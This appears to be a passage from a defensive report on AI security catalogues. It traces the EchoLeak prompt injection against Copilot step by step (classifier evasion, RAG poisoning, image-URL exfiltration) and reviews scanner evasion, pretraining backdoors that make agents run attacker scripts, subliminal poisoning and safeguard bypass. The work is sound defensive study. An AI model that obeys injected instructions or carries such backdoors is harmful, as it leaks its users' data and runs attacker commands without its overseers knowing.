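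The filter works best on sub-techniques. MITRE labels AI supply-chain compromise "realized" but labels one of its sub-techniques, hardware tampering, only "feasible". A company that bought special protection for its chips because of the parent technique's label would be relying on evidence about software, data and models.

A low label can also mean that nobody has documented an attack. For example, MITRE rates reading a target's technical blog as only "feasible". Attackers surely do read these blogs, but doing so leaves little trace.

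The other place is the 68 case studies. MITRE marks 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises, in which researchers or testers carried out the attack. EchoLeak, the data leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the exercises.

The incident label is looser than it sounds:

- In one of the 18, an outside researcher found a badly configured server at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and the case study describes what an attacker could have done with it.
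- Two were failures. A piece of malware contained a prompt injection that didn't work on the models researchers tried, and malicious code in Amazon's coding assistant didn't run because of a syntax error.
- In another, altered logos on phishing sites fooled one image classifier, but the rest of the detection system caught the sites.
- In two more, attackers used an AI service to help control malware on ordinary computers, so AI was the tool and not the target.

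The remaining 12 include a deepfake tool on sale to criminals and a set of malicious models on a public website, and MITRE names no particular victim for either. So ATLAS describes about ten successful attacks on AI systems with an identified victim. MITRE does not claim that ATLAS is a full record of incidents, and the number is a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

Case studies could also provide evidence about defences, but MITRE links them only to techniques. For example, two case studies are relevant to the mitigation "Predictive AI Ensembles", which combines the results of several models so that an attacker has to fool more than one. The phishing case supports the measure, because the other models caught what the first one missed. A case from 2019 is evidence against it. Researchers found that a malware detector made by the company Cylance had a second model that could overrule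 the first. They got the second model to approve malware by adding features of harmless files to it.

The cases suggest that an ensemble helps only if one fooled model can't determine the result. The mitigation's description includes the same advice but doesn't mention either case, so readers can't tell that there is evidence for it.

The descriptions sometimes include lessons from incidents. The malicious models on the public website were deliberately damaged files. Their harmful code ran before loading failed, and the site's scanner missed them because it needed to load the whole file. MITRE now recommends in its entry on vulnerability scanning that scanners be able to handle files that don't load completely, probably because of this case.

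### Why the entries are so brief

The main reason to build a catalogue from short opinions is speed. On 3 February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer showed how a web page could take lasting control of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. MITRE's case study of the attack has a creation date of 6 February. A proper test of the defences would have taken much longer than three days, and teams using OpenClaw needed to know about the attack at once.

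Short entries are also easy to use, since a developer can read all 12 explanations for tool misuse in a few minutes. A percentage next to each might even do harm, because it would come from one test on one product, and attackers would change their methods afterwards.

Because the entries are brief opinions, they are easy to correct when they contain mistakes. The guardrails entry, for example, refers readers to the entry on logging but gives the identifier for the one on guidelines. Readers who spot such a mistake can report it through the new ways MITRE has added for outsiders to propose changes to techniques, mitigations and case studies.

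These arguments justify a catalogue of ideas to consider, but not using the number of links as a score, which would give red-teaming 33 points and human approval 3. MITRE could also make the links more informative without slowing down much. A references field would let readers check any available evidence, and a maturity label like the one for attacks would distinguish mitigations that have withstood a serious test from those that only sound sensible.

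### What gets lost in a crosswalk

Crosswalks have the same weakness as links, because a match between two entries doesn't show how much they have in common. ATLAS has its own very small crosswalk, in which four mitigations (restricted library loading, encryption, code signing and user training) point to counterparts in ATT&CK. MITRE doesn't record whether the entries in each pair cover the same measures or only overlap.

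Larger crosswalks are harder to read because the matching is many-to-many, so one entry may match several in the other catalogue, and each of those may match several in return. For the assistant that summarises email, suppose a company matches OWASP's excessive agency risk to four ATLAS mitigations, three on permissions and one on human approval. It then matches the three on permissions to AC-06, NIST's control on least privilege. Both decisions are sensible, but someone who follows the table from OWASP to NIST will conclude that AC-06 takes care of excessive agency and will miss OWASP's advice that the user should press "send" on every draft.

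The table can also link a risk to irrelevant evidence. AC-06 covers staff accounts as well as software, so an auditor who accepts any evidence for it might count a review of staff accounts as progress on excessive agency, even if nobody had looked at the assistant's permissions.

In general, two entries that each overlap with a third may have nothing in common with each other. A crosswalk avoids most of this problem if it matches individual requirements instead of whole entries and marks the requirements that have no counterpart. In the email example, one row would then show that human approval has no match in AC-06, and the company would know to look for it elsewhere.

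## Selecting measures for one system: a worked example

A company that wants to protect an AI email assistant has no use for many of the 37 mitigations in ATLAS. Six are only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and several others concern training data or model files that the company may never handle. Following one attack from start to finish helps the company choose among the rest. ATLAS includes a suitable example, EchoLeak, in which researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data.

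### The procedure

A team can choose its measures in six steps:

1. Draw the system, including every route by which data enter and leave it.
2. List the attack techniques that apply, using the platform and maturity labels in ATLAS.
3. Look up the mitigations linked to each technique.
4. Mark the techniques that have none, and look elsewhere for measures against them.
5. Give priority to measures that take away something the attacker can't do without.
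6. Write down which measures the team left out, why, and who accepted the remaining risk.

A short script can do the lookup in step 3. Steps 1 and 5 take the most judgement.

### Drawing the system

MITRE gives advice on drawings in its entry on red-teaming. It recommends showing the system's components, data flows and outside services, the points where a person makes a decision, and the trust boundaries, which are the places where data from a less trusted source enter a more trusted part of the system. For an assistant like Copilot, the main flows are:

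- Mail arrives in the user's inbox. Anyone who knows the address can send it.
- Software indexes the mail and the user's files so that it can search them later.
- When the user asks a question, the software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
- The model writes an answer from the question and the passages.
- The user's application displays the answer and loads any images in it.

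The last flow, displaying the answer, can send data out because the web address of an image can carry text, as in the ChatGPT case described earlier. This flow is easy to forget because displaying an answer doesn't seem like sending data. The drawing also shows that a stranger's email can end up in the same prompt as confidential files.

Taking away an assistant's permission to send mail isn't enough here, because it can still leak data through an image. That remedy would have stopped the attack in the earlier email assistant example, where the attacker wanted the assistant to forward messages.

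### The EchoLeak case

MITRE's title for the case is "EchoLeak: Zero-Click Prompt Injection Targeting M365 Copilot for Data Exfiltration". Exfiltration means getting data out of a system, and "zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered the flaw. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog about language models. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. According to the security company CovertSwarm, it did so on its own servers by May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. MITRE knows of no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

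MITRE divides the attack into 12 steps. The last column of the table lists the mitigations linked directly to each step in the July 2026 release.

| Step | Technique | What happened | Maturity | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) | The researchers wrote instructions designed to get past Microsoft's injection classifier | Realized | None |
| 2 | Retrieval Content Crafting (T0066) | They put the instructions in a businesslike email that Copilot was likely to retrieve | Demonstrated | Guardrails |
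| 3 | Stage Capabilities (T0079) | They set up a web address to receive the data | Realized | None |
| 4 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | They sent the email to a user's inbox | Demonstrated | None |
| 5 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) | The instructions looked like harmless business text | Demonstrated | Guardrails, red-teaming |
| 6 | RAG Poisoning (T0070) | The email entered the database that Copilot searches | Demonstrated | Guardrails, red-teaming |
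| 7 | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (T0051.002) | The user later used Copilot, which retrieved the email | Demonstrated | Logging, validation, red-teaming |
| 8 | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (T0085.000) | Copilot collected sensitive data that the user's account could reach | Demonstrated | Logging, permissions for privileged agents, permissions for single-user agents, separation of components |
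| 9 | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (T0067) | The answer didn't point to the email as its source, and its links had a format that got past link redaction | Demonstrated | None |
| 10 | LLM Response Rendering (T0077) | The answer included an image whose address contained the data, and the application tried to load it | Demonstrated | None |
| 11 | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (T0025) | The request went through a permitted Microsoft Teams service, which contacted the researchers' address | Realized | Access control at rest |
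| 12 | External Harms (T0048) | A real attacker could have disclosed confidential business data | Realized | None |

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the attack as a chain of bypasses. It got past the injection classifier, which looks for hostile instructions, and link redaction, which removes suspicious links from answers. The third defence in MITRE's account is a content security policy, which limits the sites from which an application may load content. Microsoft therefore had three relevant defences, and the researchers defeated all of them.

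### Filtering by platform and maturity

A company designing a new assistant won't have a case study of an attack on it, so it has to use ATLAS's platform labels to find the likely techniques. The four labels are predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI and enterprise (ordinary company computing). Since Copilot mostly answers questions, "generative AI" would be a natural choice.

That filter finds nine of the 12 EchoLeak techniques. It misses the attacker's web address and the final transfer of data, which MITRE labels only as enterprise, and the triggered prompt injection, which is labelled only as agentic and is the step where the hostile instructions take effect. For an assistant that reads outside text and has access to company data, selecting generative, agentic and enterprise together is safer, although it produces a longer list.

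Filtering by maturity would lose even more. Only four of the 12 techniques are "realized": writing the prompt, setting up the web address, the final transfer, and the resulting harm. A company that looked only at these four would miss the injection and the collection of data, and would find only one linked mitigation, access control at rest. MITRE's maturity filter is more useful for choosing what to read first than for excluding techniques.

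### What the links cover

Six of the 12 steps have no linked mitigation. The company could do something about three of them: the arrival of the email, the disguised answer and the loading of the image. It has no control over writing the prompt or setting up the web address, because the attacker does both, and the harm in step 12 results from the other steps.

The table has 13 direct links. If sub-techniques also inherit their parents' links, the total rises to 18. The triggered injection gains guardrails, written guidelines, model alignment and access control for production models. Data collection gains permissions for shared tools. The number of steps with a link is still six, because both steps already had one.

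The result changes if a technique inherits the mitigations linked to its sub-techniques. "External Harms" then gets three mitigations, and the company can report coverage of seven steps out of 12. But all three are linked because they protect against the theft of AI models and training data, which has nothing to do with confidential email. A company should therefore state its counting rule when it reports a coverage figure.

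With direct links only, three mitigations are enough to cover all six linked steps:

- Guardrails cover steps 2, 5 and 6.
- Logging covers steps 7 and 8.
- Access control at rest covers step 11.

No other set of three or fewer measures does this. A company could adopt these three, truthfully report that it has a measure for every EchoLeak step for which ATLAS lists one, and still lose its data in the same way.

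### Why the three measures could all fail

Microsoft already used a classifier as a guardrail, and the researchers wrote their email to evade it. A different classifier might have caught this email, but an attacker could then have reworded it. Test results for guardrails are in the section on language-model applications. The coverage of steps 2 and 6 also rests on a single judgement, because MITRE uses the same sentence to explain both links.

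However, the guardrails entry covers much more than classifiers. It also includes lists of permitted sources, checks for untrusted documents, and scans of the model's answers. A rule that kept all mail from outside senders out of the prompt would count as a guardrail, and it would work however innocent the email looked. A tick next to "guardrails" could therefore refer to the kind of measure that failed or to a kind that might have worked, so the company needs to record which one it has.

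Logging doesn't stop an attack by itself. In EchoLeak, the data left when the application loaded the image, so an alert would probably have come too late to prevent the leak. Logs could still help the company find other users who had received the email, but they would have to include the passages Copilot retrieved and the answers it gave, because the user's question would look normal.

Access control at rest is the weakest of the three here. MITRE's entry is about stored models and training data, and doesn't mention mailboxes. Its only explanation of the link is "Access controls can prevent exfiltration." That is reasonable when a thief copies a model from a company's server, which is also an example of the technique in step 11. In EchoLeak, Copilot used access that the user already had, and the user's own application sent the data out, without anyone breaking into a data store.

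Choosing by the number of covered steps can also lead a company to pick the worse measure. If it replaced logging with tighter permissions for the assistant, it would probably be better protected, because the assistant could collect less data. But coverage would fall from six steps to five, because the permissions entries have no direct link to the triggered injection. If sub-techniques inherit links, the same change would not reduce coverage, because guardrails would then cover the injection.

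### Measures that would have cut the chain

Willison argues that this kind of theft is possible whenever a system combines three things: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. If he is right, a company needs to remove only one of the three to prevent the theft. The trifecta is a better guide than the list of 12 steps, because the attacker can skip some of them. For example, the attacker needs the disguises in steps 5 and 9 only if there are filters to get past.

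**The way out** is probably the easiest of the three to remove. If the application never loads external images in the model's answers, step 10 fails. Users lose some pictures, which is a small loss in an email assistant.

The rule has to be strict, because a list of trusted sites is safe only if none of them will pass data on to third parties. Microsoft's content security policy limited where content could come from, but one of the permitted services would fetch other addresses on request. The Bard attack described earlier succeeded for a similar reason. A simpler rule is to load no images from addresses that the model wrote.

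Blocking only images would not stop the more familiar version of the attack, in which, as Willison describes it, the data leave when the user clicks a link. The company could remove outside links from answers, or allow only links that contain no data from the prompt, though the second rule is harder to enforce.

**Private data.** Copilot could search whatever the user's account could reach. MITRE's rule that an assistant should have no more access than its user would not have helped, because the attack stayed within the user's permissions. The company would have had to give the assistant less access than the user had, for example by keeping it out of legal and personnel files. CovertSwarm reports that Microsoft has added controls that let organisations choose which documents and messages Copilot can read. Narrower access reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it, since an email assistant has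 to read email and many mailboxes contain secrets.

**Malicious text.** Keeping outside mail out of the index would have stopped the attack at step 6, but it would also make the assistant nearly useless to a sales team that deals with customers by email. A compromise would be to let the assistant read an outside message only when the user selects it, and to block searches of other mail and files while that message is in the prompt.

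MITRE's mitigation "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data" is based on much the same idea, but it isn't linked to any of the 12 steps. MITRE links it to the misuse of tools, and the case study doesn't describe the leak as a tool action. Human approval isn't linked to the chain for the same reason. A team that looked only at linked mitigations would miss both, so reading the titles of all 37 before choosing is worthwhile.

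For most companies, I expect the best order is to block the route by which data could leave, then narrow the assistant's access, then restrict outside mail where the business can tolerate it.

 The case can't confirm this order, because MITRE records that Microsoft fixed the flaw but not how.

The company can test its choice without waiting for an attack. In its entry on red-teaming, MITRE suggests planting fake secrets in the data and trying to extract them, including by exploiting how the application displays answers. To test against EchoLeak, a tester could send a harmless email of the same kind and check whether a request containing the fake secret reaches a server the tester controls.

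The measures a company can apply depend on whether it builds its own assistant. A team that builds one decides how answers appear on the screen, while a Copilot customer relies on Microsoft for that and can mainly control what the assistant may read. The customer should ask Microsoft in writing which outside addresses the application will load.

### Recording what is left out

A record of rejected measures saves the next reviewer from repeating the work, and shows whether the company made a decision or simply overlooked something. For a company that built its own email assistant, part of the record might look like this:

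| Left out | Reason | Remaining risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding all outside mail | Sales staff need to search customers' messages | A hostile email can still reach the model and distort an answer | Head of sales |
| A second injection classifier | Attackers can write text to evade it, and the way out is already closed | Some known injections get through | Head of security |
| Human approval of actions | The assistant only reads and answers | None at present; review if it gains a tool that acts | Product manager |
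| Memory hardening | The assistant keeps nothing between sessions | None at present; review if it gains a memory | Product manager |
| Query limits as a defence against this attack | One email is enough | None from this attack; high usage costs are a separate matter | Head of security |

Whoever accepts a risk should be someone who would have to answer for the loss. A developer with a launch date to meet has a reason to accept too much risk. In the first row, the head of sales benefits from searching outside mail and is responsible for the customers' data, so the head of sales should make the decision.

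Each row also needs a date and the ATLAS release number, since a later release may add a mitigation for image loading. The coverage figures above apply only to release 2026.07.

### Starting from a baseline or a list of risks

With NIST's overlays, the organisation instead begins with a baseline, a fixed set of controls for systems of a given importance, and then adapts it. NIST's January outline assumes a moderate-impact system, one where a breach could do serious harm. To build an overlay, NIST matches the attacks in its classification to controls in SP 800-53, identifies which controls the organisation should already have from the baseline, and tailors the controls to a particular use. Tailoring can mean filling in a setting, changing the wording of a requirement, or adding guidance. The organisation then decides whether the controls need further changes for its own system.

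With this method, NIST does most of the attack analysis once, for a typical system, which leaves each organisation less to do. A baseline also covers dangers that analysing attack chains would miss. For example, the outline's candidate controls include automatic voltage regulation, which an organisation would not think to add after studying EchoLeak.

The weakness is that a company's system may not be typical. The two examples in NIST's outline are a system that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants. Neither is much like an assistant that reads mail from strangers.

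Even so, the outline contains some useful ideas for the email assistant. One of its 11 worked controls is "Prevent Exfiltration", and its further candidates include "Information Output Filtering" and a control that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. Judging by their titles, these fit the risks from incoming outside email and from data leaving the system better than most of the mitigations that ATLAS links to the chain. "Prevent Exfiltration" isn't in the moderate baseline, so a company that adopted only the baseline would not include it.

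FINOS starts from risks and recommends a "heuristic risk identification framework", a set of rules of thumb for deciding which of its risks matter most in a given use. For the email assistant, this would probably reveal problems that don't involve an attacker and that a team working only from EchoLeak would miss, such as summaries that leave out an important point one time and include it the next.

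A list of risks is less helpful for deciding where to interrupt an attack. FINOS mentions malicious content in retrieved documents, for example under the operational risk "Inadequate System Alignment", where a security team might not look. But the entry doesn't trace the data from the inbox to the attacker's server, so a reader would have to work out that a good place to intervene is where the answer is displayed.

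A company that already has a baseline should probably keep it and check it against a few attack chains like EchoLeak, looking for routes by which data could still leave the system. A small company without a baseline could start with the chains, but should choose several with different outcomes, because blocking images and links would not stop an attacker who wants the assistant to give the user a false bank account number.

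## Measures for training data, models and the software supply chain

A company that builds an email assistant on a hosted model never handles the training data or the model file, so it has to rely on its supplier to protect them. A company that downloads models, trains its own or sells access to them has to provide this protection itself. Signatures work well for a narrow purpose, but filters for poisoned training data have a much more mixed record.

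### Signing model files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common model-signing format from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. The publisher's software computes a checksum for each file in the model's folder, lists the checksums, and signs the list with the publisher's private key. The user's software recomputes the checksums and checks the signature with the matching public key. The format keeps the signature in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models (OpenSSF, 2025).

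The main choice is which files to sign. Publishers often sign the weights but leave out prompt templates and configuration files, which people like to edit later. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that gets past partial signing. Signing the entire release, and checking it when the model runs, would stop the attack because any edit would break the signature. This takes extra work because, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, a company has to compute the checksums and sign again each time it fine-tunes or compresses a model, and the largest models exceed a terabyte.

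A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files. Like a checksum, it doesn't prove that the files are harmless, since a publisher can sign a poisoned model, knowingly or not.

People who run language models on their own computers usually use a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Often someone other than the model's developer made that copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can add a backdoor and still sign the result validly. The developer's signature doesn't help, because it covers only the original model, which the user never runs.

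One remedy is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models. None recorded everything a third party would need to repeat the conversion, and all of them omitted the build environment, such as compiler settings. But when they supplied the missing settings for four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Publishers could therefore make most copies checkable by recording a few more details. However, repeating the conversion would also reproduce any backdoor in the original model.

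There seems to be no recent count of how many published models carry a signature. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking those signatures at download is still manual. On Hugging Face, developers sign individual changes to a repository instead of the finished files, so one model can contain both signed and unsigned changes. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound.

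The closest recent figures on signing are for program code. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of about 400,000 sampled changes that developers pushed to GitHub. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found that 17.59% of the changes in a collection of 5.87 billion were signed. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that nearly everyone signs on Maven, a site for Java packages that requires signatures, and that news of attacks had no visible effect on signing. A signature requirement from Hugging Face would probably increase signing more than further warnings would.

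### Safe formats and scanners

Pickle files can run commands when they open, so the simplest protection is to use a format that holds only data, such as safetensors. Organisations may have to convert older models and give up some that depend on custom code. Data-only formats still carry risks, because a GGUF file can contain a malicious prompt template and the software that reads a model file can have flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in Keras and Skops, two machine-learning libraries, that let a model file open a command shell on the user's computer.

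Teams that still need Pickle can use scanners that look for dangerous instructions in the file. Many scanners work from a list of forbidden functions, and an attacker can evade them by using a function that isn't on the list or by reaching a forbidden one indirectly. *PickleBall* (2025) describes an attack that got an operating-system command past the scanner ModelScan by referring to the command through a trusted part of PyTorch, the library that loads many of these models.

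In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested five tools on 3,000 malicious files they had created and 3,000 popular models they assumed were harmless.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Compares functions with an approved list and traces data through the code | 3,000 | 2,834 |
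| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows only approved functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

The two zeros are less serious than they look, because Pradhan and colleagues designed their attacks to evade such tools, and PickleScan caught all five files that used an older technique. All three new attacks also need the victim to install or download something besides the model.

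The attack that was hardest to catch pairs a model file with a package that replaces a trusted function with a malicious version. The model file then calls that function, which is on the approved list. PyTorch's loader stopped only 39 of 1,000 such files, and none of the five scanners on Hugging Face flagged the sample the researchers uploaded. Scanning the model more carefully would not help much, because part of the attack is in the package. Teams should review any package listed in a model's setup instructions.

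ModelTracer had the best overall result, but it detects a malicious command only after the command has run, so it should be used on an isolated machine that holds nothing sensitive.

False alarms matter because malicious models seem to be rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports that its tool flagged 23 of 77,974 model files from Hugging Face as suspicious. At the false-alarm rates in the table, PyTorch's loader would raise about 1,400 false alarms on a collection of that size, and Fickling would raise more than 73,000. General malware rules also raise false alarms. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), such rules matched 6.98% of the sampled Hugging Face repositories, mostly because of harmless features such as an unusual file format.

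For most teams, the sensible order is to prefer data-only formats, leave PyTorch's restricted loader switched on, and open any remaining Pickle files on an isolated machine. A clean scan adds some reassurance but doesn't justify skipping these steps.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts of a software product. For an AI model, it should also name the training datasets and the base model that the developer adapted. If a company learns that a dataset was poisoned, it can use these lists to find which of its models used that dataset, although the lists don't block the attack itself.

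An AI bill of materials is useful only if someone has filled in the details. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6% have a listed base model and 7.1% have listed training datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that bills generated from Hugging Face repositories had all the required fields but little information specific to AI. A bill can therefore pass a format check and still be nearly useless for tracing a poisoned dataset.

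MITRE recommends signing these bills of materials, which protects the list from tampering but doesn't fill in missing entries. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that even a complete, signed bill shows what is in a package but not which site distributed it. A company that wants to accept packages only from its own internal site needs a separate check of where each package came from.

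### How much poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, while 100 were too few. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the planted documents taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

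*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous attack than one that produces gibberish. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a software fix, and stated that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a script the attacker controls. Hu and colleagues then used only clean data to train the models into agents that operate a computer.

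The backdoor survived. With poison making up 0.1% of the original training text, the agents ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on these shares of the test prompts:

| Model size | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user's own request might include by chance. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to plant, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. The rise with size is worrying because all of these models are small by current standards, but three sizes aren't enough to predict what would happen in a much larger model.

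In this experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). But Hu and colleagues still had some success against the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained about 420,000 tokens. The attacks differ, but both suggest that an amount of text one person could easily generate and post online may be enough.

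These results also weaken the common assurances that later training on clean data will remove a backdoor and that testing will reveal one. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly when they continued training on clean text, but in Hu and colleagues' largest model the backdoor's success rate hardly changed through three stages of clean training. MITRE's mitigation "Validate AI Model" recommends testing for triggers, which is difficult when the tester doesn't know the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and on one set of ordinary requests they never produced the malicious command.

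### What filters remove

MITRE's entry "Sanitize Training Data" recommends detecting and removing poisoned data before training, and doing so repeatedly for models that keep learning. Developers of language models already filter web text heavily, but mainly for quality. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four public sets of quality filters also remove poison. The test data came from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed faulty text and code to programs that collect training data. By the researchers' count, 66.5% of its code samples contained errors such as reversed logic.

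The second column of the table gives the share of Poison Fountain's output that passed each set of filters, and the third gives the share of unfiltered real material that passed. The last column is an estimate of how many documents an attacker would have to post for 250 to get through at the same rate.

| Filters | Poison kept | Real material kept | Documents to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% | About 270 |
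| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% | About 490 |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% | About 1,900 |
| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% | About 250,000 |

DCLM rejects nearly everything, so its removal of poisoned text doesn't show that it is a strong defence. None of the filters removed text because it was wrong. Most of the poisoned text they removed failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, which also tends to exclude technical writing in general. FineWeb's filters kept 13.0% of the poison but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation.

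The estimates in the last column also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt. Because the filters are public, an attacker can test pages against them and post only those that pass. For one kind of machine-generated nonsense page, just adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Some of this material has already reached real datasets. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and one nonsense page in the published FineWeb dataset. They didn't train a model on any of it, so the study doesn't show whether it does damage.

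Filters built to find poison do much better. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for pairs of images and text, found an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 poisoned datasets and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean data. *GradSentry* (2026), which looks at how each example would change the model during fine-tuning, caught every poisoned sample in 16 test settings. Even an imperfect filter can help, since one with TraceGuard's detection rate would leave about four of 250 poisoned documents. But these tests used particular attacks, and an attacker who knows the filter may find a way around it.

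In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) present an attack that filters may be unable to stop. They told one model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the country or showed any liking for it. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion, still became noticeably pro-British. The effect survived 11 defences, including one in which another model that knew exactly how the attack worked removed suspicious answers, and one in which a model rewrote every answer.

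In the main experiments, however, every example in the dataset came from the poisoned source. 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, the number of poisoned documents mattered more. A company that fine-tunes on a single dataset written by somebody else's model is therefore much more exposed than one that mixes in a few such examples.

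A filter can't help much when the poisoned examples look like clean ones, so it matters who produced the data. Provenance means recording where each part of a dataset came from and when the company collected it, along with a checksum of its contents at the time. If an attacker later buys an expired web domain and replaces its contents, the company can detect the change by comparing checksums. Provenance is practical for fine-tuning, where a company may use a handful of datasets and can choose suppliers it trusts. For billions of web pages by unknown authors, a developer can at best exclude known bad sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching the forums where people announce poisoning tools, because they found all three sources that had reached Common Crawl there.

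### Controlling access to the model

A company that sells access to a model can require customers to log in, limit how much they use it, reduce the detail in the model's answers, and encrypt the model file. Three ATLAS cases show where these measures fail.

The first is the earlier example of companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The overall average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each. A quota might have slowed Moonshot down. It would have done less against the resellers that supply such accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000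 at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

Per-account limits fail here because each account can look normal. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which shared payment methods, sent requests at coordinated times and repeated similar prompts. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. Anthropic has since added detection tools and stricter checks on the types of account that attackers most often abused, but its announcement doesn't give detection rates or the number of honest customers affected. To be useful here, a quota has to cover a group of linked accounts, and the hard part is working out which accounts are linked.

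Giving less detail in answers protects predictive models from copying better than it protects chatbots. A fraud detector can return "suspicious" without the exact score, so someone trying to copy the model needs more queries to learn the same thing. A chatbot's answer is the product, so the provider can't leave much out. The provider can hide the model's reasoning, but DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

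In the second case, according to MITRE, a group known as Storm-2139 collected valid customer credentials that were exposed in public sources and used them to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group built a tool to bypass the safeguards and sold access to others, who made abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities. The customers whose accounts the group used lost money.

A thief who has a customer's key can pass authentication as that customer. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping keys out of published code, replacing them often and restricting their use to the customer's own network addresses. A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody notices the theft. A quota on a single account would be useful here, although it did little against thousands of accounts.

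In the third case, researchers from the company Skyld took apart the Google Photos app for Android and recovered its AI models for tasks such as detecting faces. Some of the model files were encrypted. According to MITRE's account, the researchers waited until the app decrypted those files to use them, then copied them.

Encryption protects a model on a stolen disk or in transit. It protects much less against the phone's owner, because the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. MITRE's alternative is to keep the model on the company's own servers. The app then needs a connection, users have to upload their photos, and an attacker can still try to copy the model by querying it. For a photo app, it may be more reasonable to accept that someone will extract the model. The company should then keep secrets out of the model and not use the same model for anything critical, such as unlocking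 a door.

### Making predictive models harder to fool

Someone who has extracted a model can also look for its mistakes in private, with no query limit. For example, an attacker with a copy of an image classifier can compute which tiny changes to a picture will push the classifier towards a wrong answer. MITRE lists several defences against such inputs, but again gives no success rates.

Adversarial training prepares the model by attacking it during training. For each training picture, the software searches for the small change that causes the largest error, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

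max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε,

where x is the picture, y is the correct answer and L measures the error.

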